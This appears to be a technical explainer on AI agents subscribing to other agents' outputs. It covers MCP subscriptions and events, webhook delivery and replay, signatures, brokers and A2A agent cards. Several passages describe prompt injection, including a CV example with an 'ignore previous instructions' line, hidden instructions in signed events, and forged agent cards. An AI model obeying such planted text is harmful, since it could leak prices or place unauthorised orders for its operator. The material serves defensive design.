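# Federation of AI agents: how one agent system subscribes to the outputs of others

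## What it means for one agent system to subscribe to another

In a federation of AI agents, agent systems with different operators exchange outputs under shared rules, while each operator keeps control of its own system. One agent system can take part by subscribing to another, which means making a standing request for its future outputs and acting on them as they arrive, often without a person looking at each one. The system that makes the request is the subscriber, and the agent system or AI product that supplies the outputs is the publisher. Programs have taken feeds from one another for decades, using much of the same technology. But now a language model reads the feed, and language models can't reliably separate the facts in a message from any commands in it.

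### What an agent is, and what it reads

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions to carry out a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, identifies agents by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into real actions (such as a database query, an email or a purchase) and feeds the results back as new text. A script that sends the morning's headlines to a language model and emails out the summary uses AI, but it isn't an agent in this sense because it has no loop. An agent system is one or more agents with their tools, memory and permissions, under one operator.

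At each step, the model works from its trained weights and the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take as input at once. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how this window combines the system's instructions, the user's requests, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning into one continuous sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers put tags around each part to mark its role, and they train models to give the roles different authority. A model should act on a user's request but treat a web page fetched by a tool only as information. But the tags are part of the same token sequence as everything else, so the model has to learn to follow them through training, and its architecture does not enforce them.

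Parameterised queries keep commands separate from data, so a developer who uses them can be sure that the database engine will never run the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent separation. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection.

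In an indirect prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent will read so that the model follows the text as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

### A purchasing agent with three feeds

Take a firm that supplies hospitals. Its purchasing agent can read the firm's contracts and place orders, and it subscribes to three publishers:

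- a supplier's stock agent, which reports changes in what the supplier has available;
- a commercial AI news-summary product, which reports things like recalls, strikes and port closures;
- an instance of the same purchasing agent at a sister company, which passes on what it has learned about prices and delays.

An instance is one running copy of an agent system or model, with its own context and permissions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to a context window and the user who started it, so for most purposes one chat session is one instance. The two purchasing agents run the same software but can behave quite differently on the same day, because they have read different contracts and followed different people's instructions.

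Parts of this already exist. Reid and colleagues point to Pactum, whose agents negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. The companies they spoke to in mid-2026 had plenty of agents but rarely connected them by design. Agents more often came into contact through shared documents, calendars and code. These findings come from a selection of firms rather than a survey, but they suggest the purchasing agent is somewhat ahead of ordinary practice.

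### Subscription and its neighbours

The idea of one agent subscribing to another is older than language models. FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, wrote a definition in 2000 for the software agents of the time. It treats a subscription as a persistent version of a single query: the receiving agent answers once, and then answers again whenever the thing in question changes. In FIPA's notation, where *i* is the subscriber and *j* the publisher:

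subscribe(*j*, Ref *x* *d*(*x*)) ≡ request-whenever(*j*, inform-ref(*i*, Ref *x* *d*(*x*)), ∃*y* B*ⱼ*(Ref *x* *d*(*x*) = *y*))

Here *d*(*x*) is a description, such as "the number of boxes of gloves in the supplier's warehouse", Ref *x* *d*(*x*) is whatever fits it, and B*ⱼ* stands for what *j* believes. The agent *i* asks *j* to report the value whenever *j* believes that some value fits the description. This condition depends only on *j*'s belief, so a stock agent that works from last week's inventory file can honour the subscription and still send wrong numbers every time.

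*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents that subscribe to channels of events, such as document uploads, and receive a notice each time one occurs. The producer of a notice doesn't need to know who is subscribed. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) adds a broker, which checks each new message against the standing subscriptions to find agents that might want it. The broker can use a simple similarity score or have another language model choose the matches. Each subscriber describes the messages it wants, so it may receive them from publishers it never chose.

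Subscription is easily confused with other ways of moving one system's outputs into another. If the purchasing agent asks the stock agent how many boxes it has today and gets a number back, that is a single tool call. The purchasing agent chooses when to ask, and the exchange ends with the answer. Under a subscription, the publisher's events set the timing, so a message can start the purchasing agent working when nobody has asked it for anything.

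A delegated task can look like a subscription because it may produce a series of updates, but those updates stop when the task is finished. For example, a purchasing agent might ask a supplier's agent to find 500 boxes of gloves for delivery by Friday and receive progress reports until the job is done. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) distinguishes the two protocols that come up most often in this area by their purpose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly connects an agent to tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents delegate work to each other.

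Agents with shared memory read and write the same store instead of sending each other messages, and each finds whatever is there when it looks. In *Your Agent, My Agent*, David Proctor describes a working session in which his agent and a colleague's agent exchanged messages through a protocol he designed and also shared a project record for decisions and open questions. The pair produced a landing page and a code repository in about two hours. Proctor reports that the agents worked mostly through messages, and that the shared record held only one contribution at the end. Because he is reporting on his own protocol, his account is weak evidence that it is good, but it clearly distinguishes the two channels.

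Training on another model's outputs is the arrangement least like a subscription. A developer collects the outputs as examples and uses them to adjust a model's weights. Afterward, the model contains no separate message that anyone could date, trace or delete, and cutting off the source doesn't reverse the training. A subscription changes what the model reads and leaves its weights alone. If the purchasing firm drops the news product on Monday, no new summaries enter the context window on Tuesday, though old ones may remain in the agent's notes.

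### What makes it a federation

Email is the usual example of federation. A hospital and its supplier can write to each other even if they use different mail providers or run their own servers, because every server follows the same rules for passing messages on. The RFC Editor's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023) defines federation as independent installations that stay connected and interoperable so that together they provide one service.

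The same document describes problems with federation in practice. Running a mail server has become much harder as defences against spam have grown more complex, which pushes people towards large providers. A large provider can seriously harm a small one by treating its mail as unwanted, and the small one has little recourse. Shared rules make federation possible, but each operator can still refuse it. Many of the largest operators of the chat protocol XMPP, which permits federation, chose to keep their users inside a single service.

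For agents, then, the test is whether the systems have separate operators and whether shared rules bind both operators. Reid and colleagues use nearly the same test. They distinguish between systems that one organisation governs completely, systems where several organisations deploy agents under a common framework, and open environments with no common authority. The common framework normally includes an agreement on who owes what and who pays when something breaks, and a technical layer that covers message formats, identity checks and monitoring.

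The supplier's stock feed easily qualifies, assuming a supply contract and an agreed message format. The news product qualifies too, though its rules are probably just the vendor's terms of use, because Reid and colleagues accept frameworks that one party writes and the rest sign up to. The sister company is harder to classify. Common ownership doesn't settle the matter, because Reid and colleagues allow a division or even a team to count as a separate organisation if it has its own governing authority. A useful test is who can reconfigure or stop each agent. The two companies form a federation if each controls only its own agent, but if one IT department at the parent company controls both, the agents are parts of one system with two customers.

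A program with many agents can therefore fail the test. For example, a coding tool that starts several worker agents has one operator, who can inspect and halt all of them. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), an internet standards draft that has since expired, uses "agent federation" more broadly, for any case where one specialised agent brings in another. That would include a bank's personal-banking agent passing a customer to the same bank's loan agent. The draft does separate exchanges inside one administrative domain from those between domains, and only the second kind meets the stricter test.

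In federated learning, several data holders train one model together. Each computes adjustments on its own data and sends only those adjustments to be combined, and the result is a set of weights. This has little in common with the federation of agents besides the name, because the participants don't need agents and don't subscribe to each other's outputs.

### Some cases near the edge

Suppose the purchasing agent looks up a glove manufacturer and opens a web page that another company's agent wrote. Reid and colleagues would count this as a link between the two agents, because they include any channel through which one agent affects another. But it isn't a subscription, because the purchasing agent wanted the page only once and nobody agreed to supply more. If the harness fetches the page every hour, the arrangement is closer to a subscription, and the purchasing firm has most of a subscriber's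 worries. But the page's author still hasn't agreed to anything, and has no obligation to tell anyone if the page moves or goes out of date. If the site offers a feed for programs to check, it seems right to call the arrangement a subscription, even though the subscriber does the fetching.

A dashboard with AI-written shortage alerts is a standing feed, but if a human buyer reads the alerts and decides whether to order, no agent system has subscribed to it. Once the same alerts go to the purchasing agent, an agent system has subscribed, with no change on the publisher's side. It makes little practical difference whether the software that writes the alerts has the plan-act-observe loop and so counts as an agent itself. The subscriber usually can't see that from outside, and the text reaches its context window either way.

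Two instances that share a database can influence each other without exchanging messages. Chan and colleagues treat instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect some shared entity, such as a user's bank account, and a shared database is also such an entity. This arrangement is shared memory. It becomes a subscription if the database notifies one instance whenever the other writes a new row, and a federation only if the instances also have different operators and some agreement about what each may write.

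### Four questions for a subscriber

Suppose the stock agent sends a message that the supplier's glove stock has fallen from 40,000 boxes to 3,000. The purchasing firm needs to know whether the message arrived, who sent it, whether it is true, and what actions it may trigger.

A subscriber may not notice when a message fails to arrive. If the publisher sends messages only when something changes, the subscriber receives nothing both when nothing has changed and when the connection has broken. The purchasing agent would go on planning around 40,000 boxes in either case.

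Chan and colleagues' breakdown of attacks on identity records for AI systems also applies to checking who sent a message. An attacker can alter the record in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different instance. Encrypted connections and digital signatures protect against much of this, but they help less if someone has hijacked the sister company's real agent.

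A valid signature proves who sent a number, but not that the number is correct. Chan and colleagues include trust in the author among their conditions, alongside those that technology can check. Even an honest publisher can mislead a subscriber if the two firms use the same word differently. For example, a supplier might use "available" to mean boxes in the warehouse, while the buyer takes it to mean boxes not yet promised to anyone else. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure silent because each agent acts on its own reading and neither system raises an error.

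The message's possible effects depend mostly on the subscriber. This purchasing agent reads contracts and places orders, so a planted instruction could in principle lead it to disclose a negotiated price or commit the firm to a purchase. Rosenberg and Jennings warn that a malicious agent might use injection to reach the systems its counterpart can access. Reid and colleagues note that once an order or a document has crossed to another company, the sender needs cooperation, contract terms or the courts to retrieve it. Even without an attacker, an accurate, properly signed report of 3,000 boxes could set off an order for two years' supply of gloves. David C advises concentrating on ordinary, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. For example, the ordering software can enforce a cap on order size whatever the model writes, and whether the message was forged, mistaken or just alarming.

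## How subscriptions work in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol offers two kinds of subscription. The core specification of 28 July 2026 defines a request, `subscriptions/listen`, which keeps a connection open and notifies the subscriber that something has changed. The optional Events Extension delivers the events themselves, and can do so even when the subscriber has no connection open.

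### Hosts, clients and servers

In MCP's terms, the purchasing agent's software is the host, the AI application that uses data and tools. A server is a program that the publisher runs to provide them, and a client inside the host manages the connection to one server. *Model Context Protocol in OCaml*, which reproduces an early version of MCP's architecture page, describes a host running several clients at once, which keeps the connections separate. The purchasing agent would have three clients, one each for the stock agent, the news product and the sister company. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a text format in which each request has an id and the response repeats it.

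Cloudflare's *McpClient* documentation describes tools as functions an agent can call and resources as data it can read. The supplier might offer a tool that reserves stock and a resource at the address `stock://gloves` that holds the current number of boxes. In the core protocol, clients mostly subscribe to resources, though they can also ask to be notified when the server's list of tools changes.

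### Listening for changes

To subscribe, the client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request with a filter. The filter has four fields, according to *Notification Subscriptions*, a Model Context Protocol guide for Ruby developers. Three cover changes to the server's lists of tools, resources and prompts (ready-made prompt templates), and the fourth names particular resources to watch. The protocol's specification forbids the server from sending any type of notification that the client hasn't requested.

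The server first replies with an acknowledgment that lists the part of the filter the server will honour, which may be less than the client asked for. If the purchasing firm asks about glove stock and delivery dates, but the acknowledgment lists only glove stock, the firm can't assume that delivery dates are unchanged just because it receives no notifications about them. Its harness should compare the acknowledgment with the request and check the missing item on a schedule.

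When the stock falls, the server sends something like this:

```json
{
  "method": "notifications/resources/updated",
  "params": {
    "uri": "stock://gloves",
    "_meta": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/subscriptionId": 7 }
  }
}
```

The 7 is the id of the request that opened the stream, so a client with several streams can tell which one a message belongs to. The message doesn't contain a stock figure, so the client has to send a separate request to read `stock://gloves`. The response contains the number 3,000.

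The Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* documentation for Python developers describes each notification as "this changed, refetch if you care". Because a notification carries no content, two about the same resource are no more useful than one, and software at either end can drop the repeats when messages pile up. If the stock falls from 40,000 to 20,000 and then to 3,000 within a second, the client may get one notification and read only the last figure. This is fine for a stock level, where the latest number replaces the earlier ones, but it would be a poor way to send order cancellations, because each one matters separately.

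A publisher can get around this by making the resource a list that keeps past entries. Intel's *MCP Subscription Reference* describes a monitoring product whose notifications carry only the address of a list of alerts. The client reads that address with the id of the last alert it has seen, and the server returns the newer ones. The list contains only alerts that the monitor delivered, so the client has to call a separate query tool for the full record, which includes alerts held back during a cool-down period.

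The harness can receive the notification, read the resource and compare the number with a reorder level in ordinary code. It needs to start the language model only if there is a decision to make.

### What a broken stream loses

A stream stays open until the client cancels it, the server closes it or the connection fails. When a server closes a stream deliberately, the last message it sends is a response to the original `subscriptions/listen` request. If the connection ends without that response, the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification treats it as an unexpected disconnect, and the client may try to reconnect. If the client and server are programs on the same computer connected by a pipe (called stdio in MCP), the client has to subscribe again after reconnecting, because the server keeps no record of the earlier subscription.

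In earlier versions of MCP, a server could number the messages on a stream, and a client that lost its connection could give the last number it had seen and ask for the rest. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removed sessions, which let a server keep information about a client between requests, and the July specification dropped redelivery. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, which makes a large service much easier to run, but a copy that keeps no record of a client can't identify which messages that client missed.

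Suppose the purchasing firm's connection drops at 10:00, the glove stock falls sharply at 10:05, and the client reconnects at 10:10. The server couldn't notify the client at 10:05, and it won't send the notification later, even if the client subscribes again.

The Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* documentation for Python clients makes the client responsible for recovering from a dropped stream. The Python software raises an error when a stream drops, but it doesn't reopen the stream or replay anything, so a client that reopens one has to fetch again whatever it depends on. The client should subscribe, wait for the acknowledgment and then read the stock. If it reads first, the stock could change before the subscription starts, and the client would miss that change too.

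Reading again recovers the current state but not the history. If the warehouse ran out of boxes at 10:05 and received 3,000 at 10:08, the client would learn only about the 3,000.

A broken connection can also interrupt an ordinary request. Under the July rules, the client then has to issue the request again, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. Repeating a read is harmless, but repeating a call to reserve 500 boxes could reserve 1,000 if the first call reached the supplier and only the reply was lost. The supplier's tool therefore needs a way to recognise the second call as a repeat, such as an order reference that the buyer sends both times.

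Connections sometimes fail without either end detecting it for a while. The harness can guard against this with little overhead by reading the important resources on a schedule, even when the stream looks healthy. If it reads them every hour, the agent's stock figure can't be much more than an hour behind the figure the supplier provides.

### Polling, streaming and webhooks

Many agents run only when they have a task, so an open connection suits them badly. The Model Context Protocol's events working group set out to define a callback that lets a server notify a client without keeping a connection open. In its charter, the group also promises rules about the order of events that apply to every type of connection.

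*Add Events design sketch proposal* (pja-ant, 2026) laid out the first full design in April, with three ways to deliver an event. The proposal grew from four sets of edits to 25 during review and led to the Events Extension (SEP-3415). The sketch is now mainly useful for explaining the design, so developers should take field names and default values from the current specification.

With polling, the subscriber periodically requests events since its last cursor, which marks the last position it read in the feed. The server returns any new events and a new cursor. The subscriber doesn't need a public address, and after an outage it resumes from the old cursor. However, polling adds a delay. If the harness polls every ten minutes, news of a shortage arrives five minutes late on average. An empty response uses very little compute, provided the harness polls without calling the model.

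Streaming, or push, uses an open connection, as `subscriptions/listen` does, but its messages contain the events themselves. Shapiro (2026), in *The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)*, describes an agent that restocks an online shop and edits its product descriptions. When a person opened one of the products and began typing, the agent received an event, waited until the person finished, and then carried on. Polling every ten minutes would not have worked, since the agent could have overwritten the person's work before the next poll.

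With a webhook, the subscriber gives the server a web address, and the server sends a message there whenever an event occurs. The purchasing firm would run a small web program at that address to receive events and could leave the agent switched off until one arrives. The firm has to keep that address reachable from the internet, which many companies' networks make difficult.

The server also needs a way to remove subscriptions whose subscribers have disappeared. It can't distinguish a subscriber that is gone for good from one whose webhook is temporarily down. An expiry time solves this, because the server can delete any subscription that the subscriber hasn't renewed. pja-ant and the reviewers debated in April whether expiry should be mandatory. Smithery, a platform for MCP servers, requires it in its own version of webhook events.

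Renewal also restores the purchasing firm's subscription if the supplier's server restarts and loses its list of subscribers. With renewals every 30 minutes, the firm could go without events for up to half an hour after a restart without noticing. If a renewal creates a new subscription, the harness should therefore check for missed events.

Many of these servers will relay events from other systems. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* describes the extension as a way to subscribe to events in upstream systems, and in the April sketch, the typical server relays events from a service such as GitHub or Slack. The supplier's server might relay events from its warehouse software. Replay can only cover events that reached the server. If the link between the warehouse and the server was down, the purchasing firm can have a complete record of everything the server received and still miss the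 shortage.

### How settled the extension is

In late November 2026 the official Model Context Protocol index of proposals listed the Events Extension as Final, with a creation date of 5 October. Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* defines "Final" as a finalised proposal with a complete reference implementation. This status applies only to the proposal, since the extension has its own stages (experimental, beta and stable).

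Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP guidelines*, a first accepted proposal moves an extension to beta and a second moves it to stable. To become stable, an extension also needs a client and a server that were built independently and work together, plus a test of whether software follows the rules. The index has only one proposal for Events, so the extension is in beta unless maintainers voted to skip that stage.

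Maintainers can still make breaking changes to a beta extension, though such changes are supposed to be rare, grouped and announced first. After a breaking change, the extension should add or raise a revision marker, and a client that doesn't recognise the marker should leave the extension off. Extensions are off by default, so the supplier and the purchasing firm would both have to turn this one on. If only one of them did, they would have to fall back on the core protocol's reads and `subscriptions/listen`. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next core specification.

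Several companies have started supporting the extension, although Shapiro still called it a draft on 30 October and reported gaps in it. OpenAI's *MCP Events* guide covers event subscriptions and webhook delivery for developers who run MCP servers. Cloudflare had its own MCP event by late October, according to *Cloudflare wakes an agent with its first MCP event* (2026). Sanity, where Shapiro works, added streaming to Pi, an open-source agent harness.

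These are real implementations, but they don't all support the same features. Smithery supports webhooks but not polling, streaming or replay from a cursor. Sanity's demonstration uses streaming. A webhook-only server and a streaming-only client could both truthfully claim to support MCP Events and still be unable to exchange events. Before relying on a feed, a subscriber has to check which delivery methods the publisher supports and how far back it can replay events.

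### An hour without the webhook

Suppose the purchasing firm's systems go down at 10:00 and come back at 11:00. The supplier sends a numbered stock event every five minutes. Event 100 arrives at 9:59, and the firm saves it but crashes before replying or saving its new cursor. Events 101 to 112 occur during the outage, from 10:04 to 10:59.

The result depends on the supplier's policies. If its server retries each failed delivery for 30 minutes, and the firm's subscription expires at 10:40 because nobody is there to renew it, the server keeps retrying events from before the expiry but sends no later ones. At 11:00 the firm subscribes again and gives its last saved cursor, which points to event 99.

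By then the server is still retrying only events 107 and 108, which occurred at 10:34 and 10:39. These two arrive as late retries whatever the replay policy is. Whether the other events can be recovered depends on how long the supplier keeps old events.

| Supplier's replay policy | Events replayed | Late retries | Duplicates | New events recovered | Events lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
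| Keeps events for a day | 13 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Keeps events for 45 minutes | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| No replay | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

If the supplier keeps a day's events, it replays events 100 to 112. Event 100 is a duplicate because the firm had already saved it, and events 107 and 108 each arrive twice. If the supplier keeps only 45 minutes' worth, the replay starts with event 104, and events 101 to 103 are permanently lost. The last row resembles Smithery's version, in which a new subscription starts from the present moment.

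Duplicates are a normal consequence of reliable delivery. A server that gets no acknowledgment can't tell whether its message was lost or only the acknowledgment was. The subscriber may never get the message unless the server sends it again, but may then get it twice. *Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics* (2025), a proposal for an internet standard, defines an acknowledgment as a sign that a delivery arrived, which doesn't imply that the receiver processed it or stored it safely.

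Event identifiers let the firm remove the duplicates. Its webhook program should look up each event's identifier in a database. If the identifier is new, the program saves it with the event and only then replies to the supplier. If the identifier is already there, the program just replies. A separate program goes through the saved events and wakes the agent when necessary. If the firm's system crashes before the save, the supplier sends the event again, and if it crashes afterwards, the event is waiting in the database.

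If the system crashes after the agent orders gloves but before it marks the event as finished, the agent will handle the event again after the restart and may still order twice. Ordinary software would probably produce the same order, which the supplier might spot as a repeat, but a language model may choose a different quantity or even a different product. The ordering software should tie each order to the event that led to it and refuse a second order for the same event, whatever it contains.

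Retries can also arrive out of order. If event 107 reported 9,000 boxes and event 112 reported 3,000, a retry of 107 that arrives last could change the stock level in the agent's notes back to 9,000. Removing duplicates won't help if the retry is the first copy of 107 the firm has received. The firm can compare event numbers or times, or it can read the current stock level whenever a stock event arrives.

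The right response to missing events 101 to 103 depends on their content. A subscriber that missed three stock levels can read the current stock instead, but that wouldn't make up for three missed recall notices. The server should notify the subscriber when a replay is incomplete. The proposal that Smithery follows has a field named `truncated`, apparently for this purpose, but Smithery leaves it out. Without such a warning, a subscriber can detect the gap only if the events are numbered consecutively.

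### What a signature proves

Anyone who learns the purchasing firm's webhook address can send messages to it, so the receiving program must check which ones come from the supplier. A common method uses a secret that both sides hold. The server computes a short code, called an HMAC, from the secret and the message, and sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. If they match, the sender had the secret and nobody altered the message on the way. If the calculation also includes the time of sending, the receiver can reject an old message that an attacker has recorded and resent.

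Either side could create the secret, but in Smithery's version the subscriber creates it and passes it to the server when subscribing. The firm's webhook program can then have the secret before the first event arrives, and the firm can supply the same secret again when it renews a subscription that the server has lost. However, the firm might choose a weak secret or give the same one to several publishers. If the supplier and the news product both held the same secret, either could forge a message from the other.

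If the server creates the secret instead, it can make sure that every secret is strong and unique. But the server then has to send the secret to the subscriber, and the webhook program can't verify events until it has stored it. A badly designed server could also give all its subscribers the same secret, which would let one subscriber send forged stock reports to another.

A valid signature proves about the same thing in both arrangements: the message came from someone who held that subscription's secret. Because the purchasing firm also holds the secret, it could have written the message itself. If the firm orders two years' supply of gloves and blames a signed stock report, the signature can't prove that the supplier wrote it. A public-key signature would be better evidence, because the supplier would sign with a private key that only it holds, and anyone could check the signature with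 the matching public key.

The secret also doesn't show that a subscriber controls the webhook address it has given. A malicious subscriber could give someone else's address so that the supplier's server floods it with messages. It could also give an address inside the supplier's own network, which the server can reach but outsiders can't. This second attack is called server-side request forgery. *Standard Webhooks 1.0.0* (Willison, 2023) recommends a general webhook specification that covers protection against such forgery, as well as retries and authentication. To check who controls an address, the server can send a random value there and wait for the receiver to return it. The server should also refuse to send anything to internal addresses.

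If the server is a relay, its signature covers only the last step. The purchasing firm can verify that the supplier's MCP server sent the figure of 3,000, but not that the warehouse software produced it.

### The cost of waking the model

A webhook makes it easy to run the agent on every event, which can get expensive. Suppose the model reads 20,000 tokens of instructions, contracts and notes and writes 500 tokens each time the agent wakes. At assumed prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, each wake-up costs $0.06 for reading and $0.0075 for writing, or $0.0675 in total.

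At one event every five minutes, one product generates 288 events a day, which cost $19.44 to process. If the supplier sends separate events for 500 products at that rate, the cost is $9,720 a day, nearly all of it spent on reports of small changes in stock. The estimate also assumes one model call per event. An agent that takes five steps processes most of its context five times, although providers often charge less for recently processed text.

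Ordinary code can do most of the sorting. If the harness calls the model only when stock falls below a reorder level, and one event in a hundred does that, the daily cost drops to $97.20. The harness could also collect those events and call the model once an hour. Each batch would contain about 60 events of 50 tokens each, adding 3,000 tokens to the model's input. The daily cost would then be about $1.84, but an urgent shortage could go unnoticed by the model for up to an hour. A sensible harness might batch routine changes and pass on recalls immediately.

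The prices are illustrative, and a firm with cheaper models or shorter contracts would pay less. The ratio between the figures matters more. It depends on how often the model runs, which the subscriber controls, even though the publisher controls how often events arrive. A faulty or hostile publisher can still run up the subscriber's bill by sending more events, unless the harness limits wake-ups.

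### What the protocol leaves to the application

The April sketch treated event content as untrusted data and called for the specification to warn explicitly that such content carries the same injection risks as a tool's results. Developers need the warning because a signed event from a known supplier can look safer than it is. If the supplier's system copied a product description from a manufacturer's website, the signature also covers any instruction hidden in that description.

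Applications still have to decide how to act on a warning. In the review of the sketch, pja-ant conceded that MCP was a bit vague about how they should handle untrusted content. A webhook event may arrive when no task is running, so the purchasing firm's harness has to choose which instance to wake, whose permissions to give it, and whether to show it the whole event or only a few checked fields, such as the product code and number of boxes.

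Messages under `subscriptions/listen` give an attacker less to work with because they carry a resource's address but not its content. However, the client usually reads the resource right afterwards, so any hidden text in it still reaches the model one step later.

### Delivery through a broker

In MCP, each server delivers its own events without a message broker, which is a separate service between publishers and subscribers. With a broker, the publisher sends each event once, under a subject such as "gloves", and the broker passes it to every subscriber to that subject. The language-model broker described earlier could identify which agents a message might be useful to, but an ordinary broker only matches subject names.

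NATS, an open-source message broker, in its basic form delivers messages only to subscribers connected at the time, much as `subscriptions/listen` does. An added layer called JetStream stores messages and tracks how far each subscriber has read. If the purchasing firm used JetStream and went down for an hour, the broker would hold the events, within its storage limits, until the firm came back, even if the supplier's server was offline by then.

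The difference grows with the number of firms. If 30 buyers each subscribe to 20 suppliers directly, there are 600 subscriptions, and each buyer has to handle 20 different policies on retries, expiry and replay. With a broker, there are 50 connections and one set of policies. The broker also handles retries when a buyer's systems are down, so the supplier doesn't have to.

But somebody has to run the broker, which is simple enough inside one company. When companies share a broker, its operator can see who trades with whom and, unless the firms encrypt their messages, what they send. A broker outage also cuts off all 50 firms at once, whereas a supplier's server failure affects only that supplier's feed. If one large buyer runs the broker, its competitors may not want to send their stock enquiries through it.

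MCP's maintainers have avoided that role. The Model Context Protocol working group's charter puts general publish-and-subscribe infrastructure out of scope, beyond what the protocol itself needs. The April sketch left a way to combine the two designs, since an MCP server could act as a broker for others without any change to the protocol. Individual servers can also use brokers internally. When a supplier runs several copies of its server, the copy that detects a stock change may not be the one that holds the buyer's connection. According to the Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* documentation for Python servers, developers can connect the copies through a system such as Redis, which the buyer doesn't see.

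A broker that serves several companies also changes what the purchasing firm can verify. With a direct webhook, the supplier's server signs each message and the firm verifies the signature. If the broker checks each supplier's login and then signs the outgoing messages itself, the firm can verify only that the broker sent them. For the firm to verify which supplier an event came from, the supplier has to sign the event before it reaches the broker, and the broker has to pass it on unaltered.

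## Getting results from another organisation's agent

A feed contains only what the publisher decides to report, so when the purchasing agent needs something particular, such as a quote for 500 boxes of gloves by Friday, it has to request it. The supplier's agent may then need hours to check stock and find a lorry. The Agent2Agent protocol treats such a request as a task, with a status and an end. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), the project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026.

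### Finding the supplier's agent

In A2A, a client agent sends requests to a server agent, which does the work. Every server must publish an agent card, a JSON document that lists the server's name, abilities, address and login requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a client get the card from a fixed address on the server's domain, from a catalogue, or from a setting entered by a developer.

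The purchasing firm already buys from this supplier, so it knows the domain from the contract and can request `https://supplier.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Agentic Portal's *Agent Discovery in A2A* lists ease of implementation among the advantages of the fixed address, but the address only helps a firm that already knows the supplier's domain. A firm looking for a new supplier needs a registry, a searchable catalogue of cards. A2A has no standard registry, as Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide, so each firm has to choose, build or buy its own. The firm also has to trust the registry's operator, who decides which suppliers appear in it.

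MCP contributors have proposed a Server Card, a counterpart to the agent card that a client could read before connecting to a server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November doesn't list Server Cards among its deliverables. It does include a planned way for clients to learn about a server's tools as they need them, which would help after they have found the server.

An agent card's `supportedInterfaces` field lists the addresses where the agent accepts requests, in order of preference, with the message format and protocol version for each. The `capabilities` field shows whether the agent supports streams and webhooks. A client will discover a false claim of support when its first stream or webhook fails.

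The `skills` field is much harder to check. Each skill has a name, a description, tags and perhaps example requests, all written by the supplier. Ghumare notes that A2A doesn't define shared meanings for skills, so the client needs a language model or its own routing rules to match a task to an agent. For example, two suppliers can both advertise "urgent delivery" when one means tomorrow and the other means this week.

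### Checking the card

The purchasing agent gets the address for its orders from the card, so a forged card can divert those orders. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent framework AG2, warns that a substituted card could also drop a login requirement or advertise abilities the real agent lacks. Ghumare cites a case from the security company Palo Alto Networks in which a card is identical to a trusted one except for the address.

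The supplier can protect its card with a digital signature. Its software removes the signature field and most fields that hold only default values, then writes the rest in a standard form, with the field names sorted and no unnecessary spaces. The signature covers the exact characters, so without this step it would fail if two programs wrote the same card's fields in a different order. The software signs the resulting text with the supplier's private key. The purchasing firm's harness prepares the received card in the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key.

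The harness must still identify the supplier's public key. The signature can include an address for fetching it, but an attacker who replaces the whole card can sign the new one with their own key and include an address for that key, so the check would succeed. The firm can avoid this by getting the key separately, perhaps when it signs the supply contract, and keeping it in a store of trusted keys.

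Signing is optional in A2A. The specification recommends that clients check at least one signature before they trust a card, but doesn't require it. In AG2's framework, the developer has to turn on signing and checking separately. A supplier can therefore sign its card while its customers' agents don't check the signature.

### Logging in and sending the task

The card lists the login methods the server accepts, such as an API key or OAuth 2.0, a common system for granting one program limited access to another. The firm gets its credential outside A2A and sends it with every request. The supplier's server must check the credential each time, but the supplier decides what each customer may do. After logging in, the purchasing agent may be able to fetch an extended card, which could include a contract-pricing skill missing from the public card.

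The request might look like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-301",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Quote for 500 boxes of gloves, delivered by Friday." },
      { "data": { "product": "GLV-M", "boxes": 500,
                  "deliverBy": "2026-12-04" } }
    ]
  },
  "configuration": {
    "returnImmediately": true,
    "taskPushNotificationConfig": {
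      "url": "https://buyer.example/hooks/a2a",
      "authentication": { "scheme": "Bearer",
                          "credentials": "secret-for-this-task" }
    }
  }
}
```

The sender creates the `messageId`. The role is `ROLE_USER` for anything the client sends and `ROLE_AGENT` for anything the server sends, even if no person is involved. Each part contains exactly one kind of content: text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. This request gives the quantity twice so that ordinary code at the supplier can read it without a model having to find it in a sentence.

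A message can also include a `taskId`, which continues an existing task, and a `contextId`, which groups related tasks. If the firm later asks the same supplier for masks to go on the same lorry, it can start a second task in the same context.

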